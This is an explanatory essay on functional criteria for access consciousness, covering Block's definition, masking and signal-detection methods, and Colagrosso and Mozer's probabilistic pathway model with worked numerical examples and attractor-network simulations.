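# Functional criteria for access consciousness: when a perceptual representation becomes available to many response systems

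## What access consciousness means and how it is studied

Access consciousness is the state in which information is available to a person, animal or machine for reasoning, report and the control of action. A driver who notices that a traffic light has turned red is access conscious of the light and can brake, mention it to a passenger, or work out that the cross traffic is about to move. Much of what the brain registers never becomes available in this way. Philosophers use the term to distinguish this kind of consciousness from subjective experience. Psychologists and neuroscientists study it largely by looking for information that influences a person's behaviour even though the person cannot report it.

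In a simple case, the word *river* appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and a jumble of letter fragments, called a mask, immediately replaces it. The viewer cannot name the word and may deny that there was one. Then a second string of letters appears, and the viewer presses a key to indicate whether it is a real word. If the second string is also *river*, the key press tends to come sooner than it would after an unrelated hidden word. The viewer's brain must therefore have formed a representation of *river*, an internal state that carries information about the word. This representation could speed up a key press but did not enable the viewer to say the word aloud.

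### Block's definition

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, gave the definition from which most of the later debate starts. A state is access conscious if, because someone is in that state, a representation of its content is poised for three uses:

1. as a premise in reasoning;
2. in the rational control of action;
3. in the rational control of speech.

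Meeting all three conditions is enough for access, but Block did not think all three were necessary. A chimpanzee, for example, cannot speak but may still have access to what it sees. Speech is therefore the least important of the three conditions, although it is often the best practical guide an experimenter has.

People may have access to much more information than they can report. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block cites people with profound global aphasia, who can neither produce nor understand language but still make clear what they want. He also cites a patient who met the criteria for a vegetative state. When Adrian Owen and colleagues asked her to imagine playing tennis, her premotor cortex became active as it does in healthy people and stayed active for 30 seconds, until they asked her to stop. She would have failed any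 test that relied on speech or a button press.

Block used the word "rational" in the definition to exclude the guesses made by some people with blindsight. These people have damage to the primary visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of the visual field, yet they can reliably guess whether a line shown there was vertical or horizontal. Their guesses fall short of access because they cannot reason from the direction of the line until after they hear and believe their own guess. Block acknowledged that this standard was a choice, since access comes in degrees and kinds, and another purpose might justify a lower standard. The masked word also falls short by Block's standard, because the viewer cannot conclude that it named a body of water or type it on request.

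Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a state. Block contrasted it with access consciousness using the example of a person absorbed in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's account, the person was phenomenally conscious of the noise all along but became access conscious of it only at noon.

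Experience and access usually occur together, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one to the other. Several researchers reasoned that because blindsight patients neither experience what is in the blind field nor act on it, the function of experience must be to make information available for guiding action. Block objected that these patients also lack access to the information, which is already an obvious explanation of their failure to act.

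### What makes the criterion functional

Block's functional definition specifies what a representation must do within a system, but leaves open what the representation is made of and how it feels to have it. Access also depends on circumstances. Block observed that a thought that is accessible now may not be accessible later, just as a car is accessible to its owner only while nobody else has taken it.

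To tell whether a person has access to a representation, one therefore has to examine how it relates to the rest of the system, not just the representation itself. Block illustrated this with a model by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, in which specialised modules, such as those for faces or words, send their output to an executive system that directs reasoning and action. Content becomes access conscious by reaching the executive system, whatever went on inside the module.

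Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues propose in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness* that access is a condition of consciousness, not a kind of it. They use "access" to mean only that information in some subsystems of the brain is available to other subsystems, without an observer in the head who does the accessing. They leave open which subsystems receive the information, and unless these are named, an experimenter has nothing definite to measure.

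A functional criterion for access is also a much weaker claim than functionalism, the theory that functional role defines every mental state, including experience. Block accepts the criterion but rejects functionalism. On his definition, a robot that computed exactly what a person computes would have all of that person's access conscious states, but this leaves open whether the robot would feel anything.

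### Available information and information in use

At any moment, people could use far more information than they are using. George Sperling measured this difference in an experiment published in 1960, which Block discusses at length. Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for 50 milliseconds. People said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a tone just after the array vanished, with a high, medium or low pitch indicating the top, middle or bottom row. People could name all or almost all of the letters in the indicated row. They could not have known which row to prepare, so nearly every letter must have been available when the array vanished, although they used only a few.

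In *Availability*, David Chalmers (1997) argued that participants were access conscious of the whole array, not just four letters. He defined access as "direct availability for global control". A content meets this definition if the system could use it directly to control a wide range of behaviour, whether or not it does so. On this view, each letter was available until reporting other letters destroyed its availability. Chalmers likewise held that the noise of the drill was available before noon, although the person had not made use of it. He and Block thus start from similar definitions but disagree about whether the person had access to the drill all along.

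Block's word "poised" leaves room for the disagreement. Block glossed it as "ready and waiting", as an animal poised to attack is on the verge of attacking. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise* that being poised takes more than having a disposition. Someone who sees a book on the floor is disposed to reach for it if they want it and to mention it if asked. Almost any perception or belief brings dispositions like these, so a definition based on dispositions alone would make almost every mental state access conscious. But being poised is still a matter of what a person could or would do, and the definition does not fix how close to the verge the person must be. Someone talking over the drill might have noticed it at the first pause in the conversation. Block concluded that there was no access before noon, but that does not follow from the word "poised".

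Stoljar examines a counterexample from the philosopher Tyler Burge, in which a person pictures a rainy night in Salisbury while their mind also works, unnoticed, on some philosophical points. Those thoughts are ready for any rational use and could come to mind at any moment, but the person is not conscious of them until they do. Being ready for use therefore does not seem to be enough to make a thought conscious.

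Block responded by dropping "poised" and requiring instead that the brain broadcast the representation for free use in reasoning and action. The idea comes from global workspace theory, on which a limited-capacity system makes selected information available to many specialised systems at once. Stoljar doubts that the change helps, because "for free use" still describes something that could happen. Requiring actual use would not help either, because the unnoticed thinking presumably uses its representations too. People sometimes have the solution to a problem pop into their heads after weeks of such thinking. Stoljar instead keeps "poised" and adds that the readiness must result from attention to the content.

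In a passage that Block quotes, the workspace theorists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache distinguished information that can never enter the workspace, information that would enter it if the person attended to it, and information already there. Block calls information accessible in the narrow sense only if it is already in the workspace. The broad sense also includes information that attention could bring in. Block considers the broad sense too inclusive as a condition on experience, because attention can amplify representations that everyone agrees are unconscious.

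Even the narrow sense is partly about potential. Once a representation is in the workspace, the systems for reporting, deciding and remembering can draw on it without further processing, but none of them has to. This version of the distinction, which requires only that a representation reach the systems that could respond, is probably the most useful for experiments.

### How experimenters hide a word and test for it

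Masking is a common way to keep a stimulus from awareness. The experimenter briefly shows a word or picture and presents another pattern, the mask, close to it in time or space. In an experiment by Kouider and colleagues that Block describes, masks came before and after a lower-case word, and people could not identify the word even when they had to choose from given answers. When the experimenters left out the masks nearest to the word, people could identify it.

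Naming is the most demanding test of what a viewer picked up, because the viewer must produce the right word out of the many thousands they know. Failure at naming proves little, since the viewer may still have part of the information. A forced choice is easier because the viewer only has to pick one of a few given answers, guessing if necessary. Guessing alone gives 50% correct with two answers and 25% with four. A score reliably above this chance level shows that the choices carry information about the stimulus.

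People's performance on naming and forced-choice tasks can differ from what they believe about it. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (Wiens, 2008) reviews a distinction between the subjective threshold, at which people claim they cannot do better than chance, and the objective threshold, at which they actually do no better. Stimuli between the two thresholds are interesting because people deny being able to tell them apart but still choose better than chance.

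A denial needs careful handling, however. According to signal detection theory, every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, even when the screen was blank, and a person answers "seen" when the evidence passes a cut-off of their own choosing. The measure of sensitivity, d′, leaves the cut-off out of account:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of word trials on which the person answers "seen", the false-alarm rate is the same share for blank trials, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2. The first sets the cut-off midway between the average evidence on blank trials and on word trials, and answers "seen" on 84% of word trials and 16% of blank ones. The second wants to be sure, so sets the cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations above the blank average, and answers "seen" on only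 31% of word trials and fewer than 1% of blank ones. If they had to pick which of two flashes contained the word, both would be right about 92% of the time. Wiens concludes that an unreported stimulus is weak evidence that experience was absent. It is also weak evidence that access was absent, since a cautious person may have the word available but think it too doubtful to mention.

Claims that a mask reduced people's accuracy to chance are also fragile. With 20 two-choice trials, a person must get at least 15 right to score significantly above chance at the usual 5% level. Someone whose true accuracy is 60% will fall short about seven times in eight and appear to be guessing. Running more trials helps, but Wiens warns that poor scores over many trials with barely visible stimuli may reflect low motivation. The result also depends on which answers people can choose from. People who cannot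 choose correctly between the labels "spider" and "snake" for a masked picture might still be able to sort the pictures into darker and lighter.

In a priming experiment, the experimenter measures whether an earlier stimulus changes a later response, as *river* did. Participants do not have to make any judgement about the hidden stimulus. Priming can also occur without a mask. In an example from Block, people count the vowels in a string of words and afterwards can neither recall nor recognise the words, nor guess above chance which ones they saw. When asked to complete "rea-" however they like, they are still more likely to produce "reason" if that word was in the string. This shows that information about the word reached one kind of response, but not whether it could have reached any other.

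Experimenters often study access by presenting the same barely visible stimulus many times and comparing brain activity between trials in which the person reported it and trials in which they didn't. Because the stimulus stays the same, the difference should show what access adds. But sorting trials by report has the same cut-off problem, and reported trials may also include brain activity from preparing the report.

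Some laboratories therefore use no-report methods, in which people perceive the stimulus without having to answer questions about it. Mudrik and colleagues find that this typically reduces activity in the prefrontal cortex substantially, although most such studies still link some prefrontal areas to conscious vision. These methods are limited for studying access, because a person who watches in silence could still answer if asked and so still has access to the stimulus.

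In the case of *river*, the viewer fails to name the word but still shows priming. Block's definition classifies the word as unaccessed but doesn't explain why. The representation may have been too faint or too brief to single out one word among thousands, but strong enough to speed up processing of the same word a moment later. Or it may have been good enough but had no working route to speech. The criterion that Michael Colagrosso and Michael Mozer presented in 2004 requires both quality and connection for access, so a failure of either would leave the word unnamed.

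## Two conditions for access, in a model of linked pathways

In *Theories of Access Consciousness*, Colagrosso and Mozer (2004) state their criterion in terms of the probabilistic information transmission model (PIT), a computer model of how information passes from perception to response. They use the model to explain how a masked word such as *river* can speed up a later response even when the viewer cannot name the word.

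PIT treats any act of thought as the joint work of several pathways, which are specialised processing systems that each map one kind of input to one kind of output. *An Information Flow Perspective on Access Consciousness* (Mozer, Mathis and colleagues, 2004), a lecture on the same theory, gives the examples of recognising written words, recognising spoken words and planning movements. Naming a printed letter takes two pathways. A perceptual pathway maps the 52 shapes of capital and small letters to 26 letter identities, and a response pathway then maps each identity to a name.

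A pathway's output at any moment is a set of probabilities that add up to 1. Shortly after a capital O appears, the perceptual pathway might give O a probability of 0.5 and Q, which looks similar, a probability of 0.3. The probability of the right letter rises over time, so early responses are more often wrong than late ones.

### One pathway as a hidden Markov model

Each pathway is a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for inferring something unobserved from a series of observations that depend on it. A speech recogniser, for example, can use one to infer a speaker's words from the sounds. The unobserved, or hidden, state may change at each time step, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present one.

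The observations in such a model usually differ from step to step. In *A Rational Analysis of Cognitive Control in a Speeded Discrimination Task*, Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber's pathways instead receive the same input for many steps and converge on a single answer with increasing confidence. Each step works like another noisy look at the same letter. The model is highly abstract because it numbers the possible shapes and does not represent their strokes or pixels.

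Let X(t) be the input to the pathway at time t, with possible values x_1, x_2 and so on, and let Y(t) be the output, with possible values y_1, y_2 and so on. The model computes the probability of each output given all the inputs so far. Three distributions determine these probabilities.

The first is the prior, P(Y(0)), the probability of each output before any input arrives. A letter that has appeared often recently may have a higher prior than the others.

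The second is the transition rule, which describes how well the pathway retains its output from one step to the next:

P(Y(t) = y_i | Y(t−1) = y_j) = (1 − b) d_ij + b P(Y(0) = y_i)

Here b is the diffusion constant, a number between 0 and 1, and d_ij equals 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The output stays the same with probability 1 − b and resets to a value drawn from the prior with probability b, so the pathway would have a perfect memory if b were 0.

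The third is the association rule, which links inputs to outputs:

P(X(t) = x_i | Y(t) = y_j) ∝ 1 + Σ_k g_ik a_kj

The terms on the right are:

- a_kj, the strength of the association between input k and output j, which reflects how much experience the pathway has had with that pair;
- g_ik, the similarity between inputs i and k, which is 1 for an input compared with itself and 0 for two unrelated inputs;
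- Σ_k, the sum over all inputs k, through which experience with one shape also affects the processing of similar shapes.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probabilities for each output come from dividing each input's value by the total over all inputs. The 1 gives every input some chance of occurring with every output, so a single step can never rule out an alternative. *Mechanisms of skill refinement*, by Colagrosso, Mozer and Huber, describes an earlier version of the model that had an adjustable constant in place of the 1 to represent the difficulty of the task.

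The association rule gives the probability of a shape given a letter, but the pathway has to compute the probability of a letter given a shape, so the model uses Bayes' theorem. At each step, it applies the transition rule to the previous probabilities, multiplies each result by the association probability for the current input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### An example with four letters

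Suppose a pathway handles only the letters O, Q, K and T, with one shape for each. All four have a prior of 0.25. The association is 3 for each valid pair and 0 for the rest. No two shapes are similar, and b is 0.05. The letter O then appears.

The association rule gives the shape O a value of 1 + 3 = 4 if the letter is O, and 1 if it is any other letter. Dividing by the total of 7 turns these into probabilities of 4/7 and 1/7, so every step favours O over each rival by four to one. At the first step the transition rule changes nothing, because the probabilities already equal the prior. The new probability of O is

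(4 × 0.25) / (4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) = 0.57

At the second step, the transition rule first pulls the probability back towards the prior: 0.95 × 0.57 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.56. Weighting by the evidence then raises it to 0.83, and the same two operations bring it to 0.94 at the third step. If the letter stayed on the screen, the probability would level off at about 0.99, where the loss from the transition rule cancels the gain from the evidence.

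Suppose the letter disappears after the third step. The simulations of Colagrosso and colleagues represent a mask by making all inputs equally likely. Such an input favours no letter, so only the transition rule has any effect. The probability of O falls to 0.91, 0.88 and 0.84 over the next three steps. Its excess over the prior shrinks by 5% per step and takes about 14 steps to halve. The simulations used the same value of b for perception, and each step stood for one millisecond, so a perceptual trace would lose half its strength in about 14 milliseconds.

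Similar shapes slow the process down. If O and Q had a similarity of 0.8, the shape O would also be fairly strong evidence for the letter Q. After three steps, O would have reached only 0.58, and Q would still be at 0.36.

### From perception to response

The model joins two pathways by copying the output of the perceptual pathway into the input of the response pathway at every time step, so the response pathway starts processing before perception has finished. The response pathway receives a probability for each letter and weights the evidence accordingly.

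The table below extends the example to a response pathway with four names. This pathway has the same associations but a smaller diffusion constant, 0.01, the value Colagrosso and Mozer used for naming.

| Time step | Letter on screen | Probability of the correct letter | Probability of the correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.83 | 0.65 |
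| 3 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 4 | No | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5 | No | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 6 | No | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The name lags behind the letter at first, then keeps gaining after the letter has gone. The gain continues partly because the response pathway treats every copy as new evidence, although nothing new has reached the eye since step 3. Colagrosso and colleagues used copying as an approximation because exact calculation over both pathways together is intractable. They interpret it as an assumption that communication between pathways is limited. Communication also runs one way, so a response cannot strengthen the perception that led to it.

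### How experience produces priming

After each trial, the model strengthens the association between an input and the output that it activated:

increase in a_ij = s × the maximum over t of [P(X(t) = x_i) × P(Y(t) = y_j)]

Here s is a step size that sets the speed of learning. The rule is Hebbian, so a link grows when both of its ends are active together. With s = 1, presenting O for three steps raises the association for the correct pair from 3 to 3.94. Presenting it for one step raises the association to 3.57, which is about 60% of that increase with a third of the exposure.

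Stronger associations make the pathway faster. If practice raised the association for O from 3 to 6 and changed no other link, the probability of O would reach 0.62 after one step and 0.88 after two, instead of 0.57 and 0.83.

The amount of learning in the perceptual pathway depends on how active its output became, not on whether that output went on to produce a response. A word can therefore prime later perception of the same word even if the viewer could not name it, which is how Colagrosso and Mozer account for priming without awareness. In their model, a single perceptual pathway produces both the priming and, when conditions allow, the access, with no separate unconscious route.

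Experience can also raise the prior of an output that has just occurred. In earlier simulations with clearly visible words, these increases had to fade within a few minutes or trials to fit the data, whereas the changes in association lasted. Colagrosso and colleagues relate the raised prior to bias and the stronger association to sensitivity. A raised prior for DIED makes a person more likely to report that word whether the screen flashed DIED or LIED, while a stronger association makes the person better at recognising DIED when it is shown. Colagrosso and Mozer left changes to the prior out of their simulations of masked priming.

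### The two conditions

Take a perceptual pathway and one response pathway, such as naming. Colagrosso and Mozer say that access to the perceptual output occurs when:

1. the output is sufficient to trigger the correct behaviour in the response pathway (the sufficiency condition);
2. the two pathways are functionally connected, so that the output can influence the response (the connection condition).

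The four-letter example illustrates both conditions. A perceptual output that gives O a probability of 0.94 multiplies the odds of the correct name by about 3.6 at each step. An output of 0.30 multiplies them by only 1.1, and an output of 0.25, with all four letters equally likely, leaves them unchanged. If the model stopped copying the output, the probability of the correct name would stay at 0.25 however clearly the perceptual pathway had identified the letter.

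Colagrosso and Mozer's first condition is that the representation has low entropy, meaning that one alternative dominates, and stays active long enough to pass into the next pathway.

The condition makes best sense if a "correct" response is one that fits the representation, whether or not the representation fits the stimulus. Suppose a viewer sees a Q, takes it for an O and says "O". The answer doesn't match the stimulus, but the viewer can report the O, remember it and reason from it, so by Block's definition they have access to the mistaken representation. Experimenters can score answers only against the stimulus, but in most trials the two standards give the same result.

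The full criterion for access consciousness requires both conditions to hold for arbitrary response pathways, not just for naming. Colagrosso and Mozer list naming, choice, evaluation and working memory as examples. Without this requirement, almost any effect on behaviour would count. The hidden *river* influences a later key press, and blindsight patients can guess the direction of a line, so in each case information has reached at least one kind of response. The full criterion also addresses which subsystems must receive the information, a question that Mudrik and colleagues left open in their definition.

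"Arbitrary" could mean every response pathway at once, or any pathway that a task might require. The first reading is too strong, because people do not name, judge and memorise everything they see, and a person with global aphasia has no working route to speech but can still have access. On the second reading, a representation counts as accessed if it could drive whichever available pathway the person needed. This is closer to what Block and Chalmers meant, but it again raises the question of how much may still have to happen before the information is used. Requiring a connection that already exists is stricter than requiring one that the brain could set up in half a second.

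The criterion allows a person to access several representations at once. Mozer and colleagues conclude in the 2004 lecture that people can, strictly speaking, be aware of several things at the same time, since the pathways for touch and vision can each settle on an interpretation at the same moment. They suggest that awareness seems unified partly because people equate it with speech, which can express only one idea at a time. On their account, attention makes access more likely by amplifying some representations over others, but the criterion does not require it. Stoljar's definition is stricter on this point because it requires the readiness to result from attention.

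### Why both conditions

Colagrosso and Mozer's two conditions combine ideas from two earlier computer models. The idea that conscious perception needs a certain minimum quality of representation comes from *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993). The idea that information must be able to travel between perceptual areas and a global workspace comes from *A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003).

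Colagrosso and Mozer point out that the earlier models, which had seemed to offer rival explanations of awareness, both concern what a perceptual system needs to influence a response system. One model deals with the quality of the representation and the other with the connection between the systems. A representation has no effect on a response system it cannot reach, and even with a good connection it is of little use if it is too poor to select a response. The two conditions are therefore compatible, and neither replaces the other.

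This is a good argument about what control of a response requires, but the paper's simulations support one of its two conditions better than the other. The simulations copy the perceptual output forward at every step, so the connection to the response is always intact, and a masked picture goes unnamed because its representation is weak or brief. The paper doesn't simulate a clear representation that fails to produce a response because the connection is missing, so evidence for the connection condition has to come from elsewhere.

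Mathis and Mozer had already combined the two ideas in 1996. Their paper, *Conscious and Unconscious Perception*, presented a model of interconnected modules, each of which quickly produces a rough output and then refines it into a stable, well-formed one. Their central hypothesis was that the stable output of any module enters consciousness. Colagrosso and Mozer credit this model with both conditions, but the hypothesis itself includes only stability, with the connections assumed. A stable state in a module cut off from all others would be conscious under the 1996 hypothesis but would fail Colagrosso and Mozer's 2004 criterion because it could not influence any response.

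The main reason for building a new model was simplicity. Colagrosso and Mozer objected that all three earlier models relied on complex neural networks with arbitrary assumptions, and that nobody knew how much the results depended on those assumptions. PIT is simpler. Colagrosso and colleagues used seven independent parameters to simulate visible priming and found that the exact values made little difference. In a 2004 lecture, Mozer and colleagues also compared a neural network version of the theory with a probabilistic one. In both, the accuracy of the second pathway depends on how familiar the first pathway's output is and how long it lasts, so this result does not depend on the details of one kind of network.

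### How pathways connect to suit a task

PIT does not explain how the brain connects pathways flexibly to suit a task. To simulate picture naming, Colagrosso and Mozer attached a naming pathway to the perceptual one. To simulate judgements of whether words are pleasant, they added a pathway for meanings and another for the judgement. In each case they connected the pathways themselves before the simulation began.

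This is a serious omission in a theory of access. Someone told to press the left key for vowels and the right key for consonants can do so on the first trial, even if they have never pressed a key in response to a vowel. The learning rules in PIT cannot produce this ability, because they make existing pathways faster or more likely to give a certain output but never change which pathways receive that output.

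The same research group had already dealt with a related problem, which was to explain when a person stops gathering evidence and responds. Mozer, Colagrosso and Huber proposed that a control process weighs the chance of error against the time taken:

cost of responding at time t = probability of error + w × t

The weight w is small when instructions stress accuracy and large when they stress speed. Because the control process has no direct information about which answer is right, it averages the cost over the possible answers, weighted by their current probabilities, and responds when the average is lowest. This rule determines when a response occurs, but not what kind of response it is. The paper covers a task with two keys and another with one key that people press only for certain letters. Both tasks use the same perceptual pathway, and the researchers again supplied a different response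 pathway for each.

The 2004 lecture suggests that the frontal areas of the brain could provide the connections, and for this reason describes global workspace theory as a complement to the group's own account. *The Brain's Router* (Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues, 2010) simulates a mechanism that could help provide these connections. Its network has "router" neurons between the sensory and motor areas, with a separate group for each combination of stimulus and response. Other neurons store the current task and excite the router groups that the task needs. Each excited group adds up the sensory evidence until the total reaches a threshold, then triggers the response.

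In one test, the researchers removed the connections that normally let sensory activity switch on the task neurons. The sensory neurons still responded strongly to the stimulus, but the router neurons never reached their threshold and no response followed. This case, in which a strong representation fails for lack of a working connection, is missing from PIT.

The router is only a partial answer, because Zylberberg and colleagues simulated just two tasks and built in the link between each stimulus and its response. Having a separate group of neurons for every combination also scales poorly, since 100 stimuli and 20 responses would need 2,000 groups. They note that a fully flexible network would have to use heavily overlapping codes, but they did not investigate how a limited number of neurons could store many tasks.

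Recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain does reuse its resources in this way. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. They found that the same subspaces, or shared patterns of activity across many neurons, carried the relevant information in more than one task, and that each task engaged them differently. With such reuse, the brain would not have to build a new set of connections for every task. But the monkeys had practised all three tasks, so the recordings do not explain how a person can follow a new instruction at once.

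## When a representation is good enough to drive a response

Colagrosso and Mozer give no threshold for the low entropy or the duration that their sufficiency condition requires. They refer readers to a fuller account "in preparation", which appears never to have come out. *Theories of Consciousness*, Mozer's notes for an autumn 2008 course, repeats the results of the 2004 lecture almost word for word. Anyone who wants the details has to piece them together from the lecture, two 1990s papers by Mozer and Donald Mathis, and later work on the same ideas.

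### Entropy and duration

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. If the alternatives have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_i p_i log2 p_i

*Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States* (Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) describes entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which alternative is true. A fair coin toss, for example, has an entropy of 1 bit.

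In the example with the letters O, Q, K and T, each letter starts with a probability of 0.25, so the entropy is 2.0 bits. Two yes-or-no questions are then enough to pick out one letter. As the probability of O rises to 0.57, 0.83 and 0.94, the entropy falls to 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 bits. When the letter disappears, the entropy rises, reaching 0.9 bits three steps later.

Whether a given entropy is low enough depends on the response. Suppose the output is split evenly between O and Q, so its entropy is 1 bit. That output is good enough for pressing one key for round letters and another for letters made of straight lines, but not for naming the letter. An even split between O and K also has an entropy of 1 bit, but is no use for either task.

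In PIT, duration can also make up for high entropy. If the perceptual output gives O a probability of 0.94, the probability of the correct name passes 0.8 after two steps. If it gives O only 0.30, with an entropy of almost 2 bits, the correct name still passes 0.8, but after 26 steps. Taken literally, the model doesn't require low entropy, because each copy counts as new evidence and even a slight lead for the right alternative produces a confident answer if it lasts long enough. This is probably a side effect of the copying, since successive copies of one faint signal share the same errors and should not count as independent evidence.

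### How an attractor network cleans up its output

The earlier models by Mathis and Mozer, which contain no probabilities, define a good representation in terms of attractors, states that a network settles into and stays in unless its input changes. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) reviews the success of such models in explaining how the brain sustains activity for working memory and corrects errors. Individual units lose their state quickly, but together they can hold one for much longer.

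In *On the Computational Utility of Consciousness* (1995), Mathis and Mozer describe modules that produce their output in two stages. A fast mapping produces a rough output, then a slower clean-up process moves it to a well-formed state, meaning one that other modules can interpret or that corresponds to a sensible movement. These well-formed states are the attractors of the clean-up network. In a module for reading, for example, they might be the meanings of known words.

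Mozer and colleagues give the equations in the 2004 lecture. The state s is a list of the activities of all the units, and each attractor j has a centre μ_j and a width β_j. The network first computes how near the state is to each attractor:

a_j = exp(−|s − μ_j|² / β_j), divided by the total over all attractors

It then updates the state:

s(t) = h[s(t−1) + w_ext e(t) + w_attr Σ_j a_j(t−1) μ_j + noise]

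Here e(t) is the input from the fast mapping, w_ext sets the strength of that input, w_attr sets the strength of the pull towards the attractors, and h keeps every activity within fixed limits.

This example uses a network with one unit, whose activity can range from −1 to +1. It has an attractor of width 1 at each end, −1 for *cat* and +1 for *dog*. The example sets w_attr to 0.1 and omits the input and noise. If the state starts at 0.2, its nearness is 0.69 to *dog* and 0.31 to *cat*, so it moves up by 0.1 × (0.69 − 0.31), or about 0.04. This brings it closer to *dog*, which strengthens the pull, and the state ends at +1. If it starts at −0.2, it ends at −1.

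An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Clean-up corrects a rough output in the right basin but makes one in the wrong basin worse, because the process doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It also discards detail, since starting points of 0.2 and 0.9 both lead to +1.

Mathis and Mozer tested whether clean-up is useful by training a module to add two-digit numbers in three steps. For 48 + 62, the first step gives the last digit, 0, and a carry of 1. The second gives the middle digit and another carry, and the third gives the first digit. The output of each step is part of the input to the next, so errors can build up. Networks with clean-up got more new problems right than networks without it, whatever the size of the training set. A trained network also paused briefly at the result of each step. Mathis and Mozer compare this to a person's awareness of intermediate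 results but not of the process that produced them.

In a second simulation, the researchers trained a module on two sequences, ABCD and AEFG, and then presented A, which could lead to either B or E. Both B and E became partly active. With clean-up, the module settled on B and completed the first sequence. Without it, the two sequences blended into a state that belonged to neither.

In the addition task, the researchers set the clean-up connections by hand so that only single digits and blanks were attractors, so some of the improvement comes from building in what counts as a digit. Later work suggests that attractors don't have to be built in. St. Clair and Noelle (2010), in *A Biologically Plausible Account of the Computational Utility of Consciousness*, found that the dynamics the theory needs arise from the balance of excitation and inhibition in a more realistic model of the cortex.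 Ji and colleagues describe a network that Sussillo and Barak trained to remember the latest signal, plus or minus, on each of three channels. Training alone gave the network eight attractors, one for each combination of signals.

### Measuring stability

A network near an attractor changes little from one step to the next. In their 1996 paper, Mathis and Mozer use this to define stability at time T:

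stability(T) = Σ_t λ^(T−t) exp(−|s(t) − s(t−1)|)

The sum runs over all the steps up to T. A step in which the state doesn't move adds 1, and a step with a large jump adds almost nothing. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, makes older steps count for less. If λ is 0.9 and the state never moves, the total climbs towards 10 and reaches about 6.5 after ten steps. The state counts as stable once the total passes a threshold.

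The 2004 lecture uses a running average of the movement instead:

D(t) = 0.9 D(t−1) + 0.1 |s(t) − s(t−1)|

The state counts as stable when D falls below 0.25. If a network has been moving by one unit per step and then stops completely, it takes another 14 steps to qualify. Both measures therefore require the state to stay still for more than a moment.

The last simulation in the 1995 paper tested whether a representation must be both well formed and persistent to affect another module. Modules A and B had ten attractors each, and the researchers trained B to match each state of A with one of its own. They started B in its first state and then held A in one of three conditions:

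| State of module A | Did B move to its second state? |
|---|---|
| Second state, held for 50 steps | Yes |
| Second state, held for 30 steps | No |
| Mixture of the second and third states | No |

This is better evidence than a correlation between stability and response, because the researchers controlled A's state directly. But the figures of 50 and 30 steps apply only to this network. B also had to leave a state it had already settled into, which probably takes a longer input than starting from neutral. The researchers tested only one mixture, so the simulation doesn't show how far A's state would have to lean towards one alternative before B followed.

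### When a response needs a stable representation

The 2004 lecture examines how much a response has to wait for perception to settle. Mozer and colleagues ran two linked pathways and plotted how long the second took to respond correctly against how long the first took to settle. A slope of 1 would mean that each extra cycle of settling delays the response by one cycle, and a slope of 0 that response time doesn't depend on settling time.

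The slope rose steeply with the number of possible responses. The last column below gives the number of bits needed to pick one of that many equally likely responses.

| Possible responses | Slope | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 3.3 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.91 | 7.6 |

If perception takes 50 cycles longer to settle, a choice between two responses comes only about 5 cycles later, but a choice among 200 comes about 45 later. A rough early output is often enough to separate two alternatives, while separating 200 takes almost everything the first pathway can deliver. The lecture shows a similar plot for the probabilistic version of the model, with 2, 10 and 50 actions.

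The slope also depended on the kind of task. It was 0.72 for a task that relied on fine detail and −0.03 for one that didn't. With practice, the second pathway began to respond before the first had settled, so experts depend less than novices on the first pathway being stable.

These slopes don't prove that the response depends on stability itself. The slope would also be close to 1 if the second pathway responded once the first pathway's representation was good enough, and this always happened a few cycles before that representation became stable. The low slopes are easier to interpret, since they show that the model can respond correctly without a stable representation.

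People can respond to a stimulus they don't report seeing. If a square flashes briefly and another square appears on each side of it about 75 milliseconds later, people report seeing only the outer two. In 1962, Fehrer and Raab asked people to respond as soon as anything appeared. People took about 160 milliseconds whether or not the timing made the first square invisible, so that square must have triggered the response even when they didn't see it. Mathis and Mozer simulated this task in 1996. The perceptual module in their simulation never settled on the hidden square, but detection took 51 cycles, about as long as when the square was visible. They predicted that the effect would weaken or disappear if people had to tell a square from a circle.

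Mozer and colleagues conclude that a stable output is sufficient to produce the correct response in any pathway connected to it. A stable output is necessary only when the person has little practice, when the response is arbitrary or complex, or when there are many alternatives.

The full criterion requires the representation to be good enough for arbitrary response pathways, including those for the unpractised, complex and many-valued responses that depend on stability. A representation can therefore trigger a key press without being stable, but it usually has to be stable to count as accessed. The hidden square does not meet the criterion because it was good enough for detection but probably for little else.

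The 1995 paper also requires that the output not set off an overlearned process. This requirement doesn't belong in a criterion for access, though it fits the common experience of driving a familiar route with little awareness of each turn. A driver who brakes for a red light out of habit can still mention the light if its representation is stable and connected to speech.

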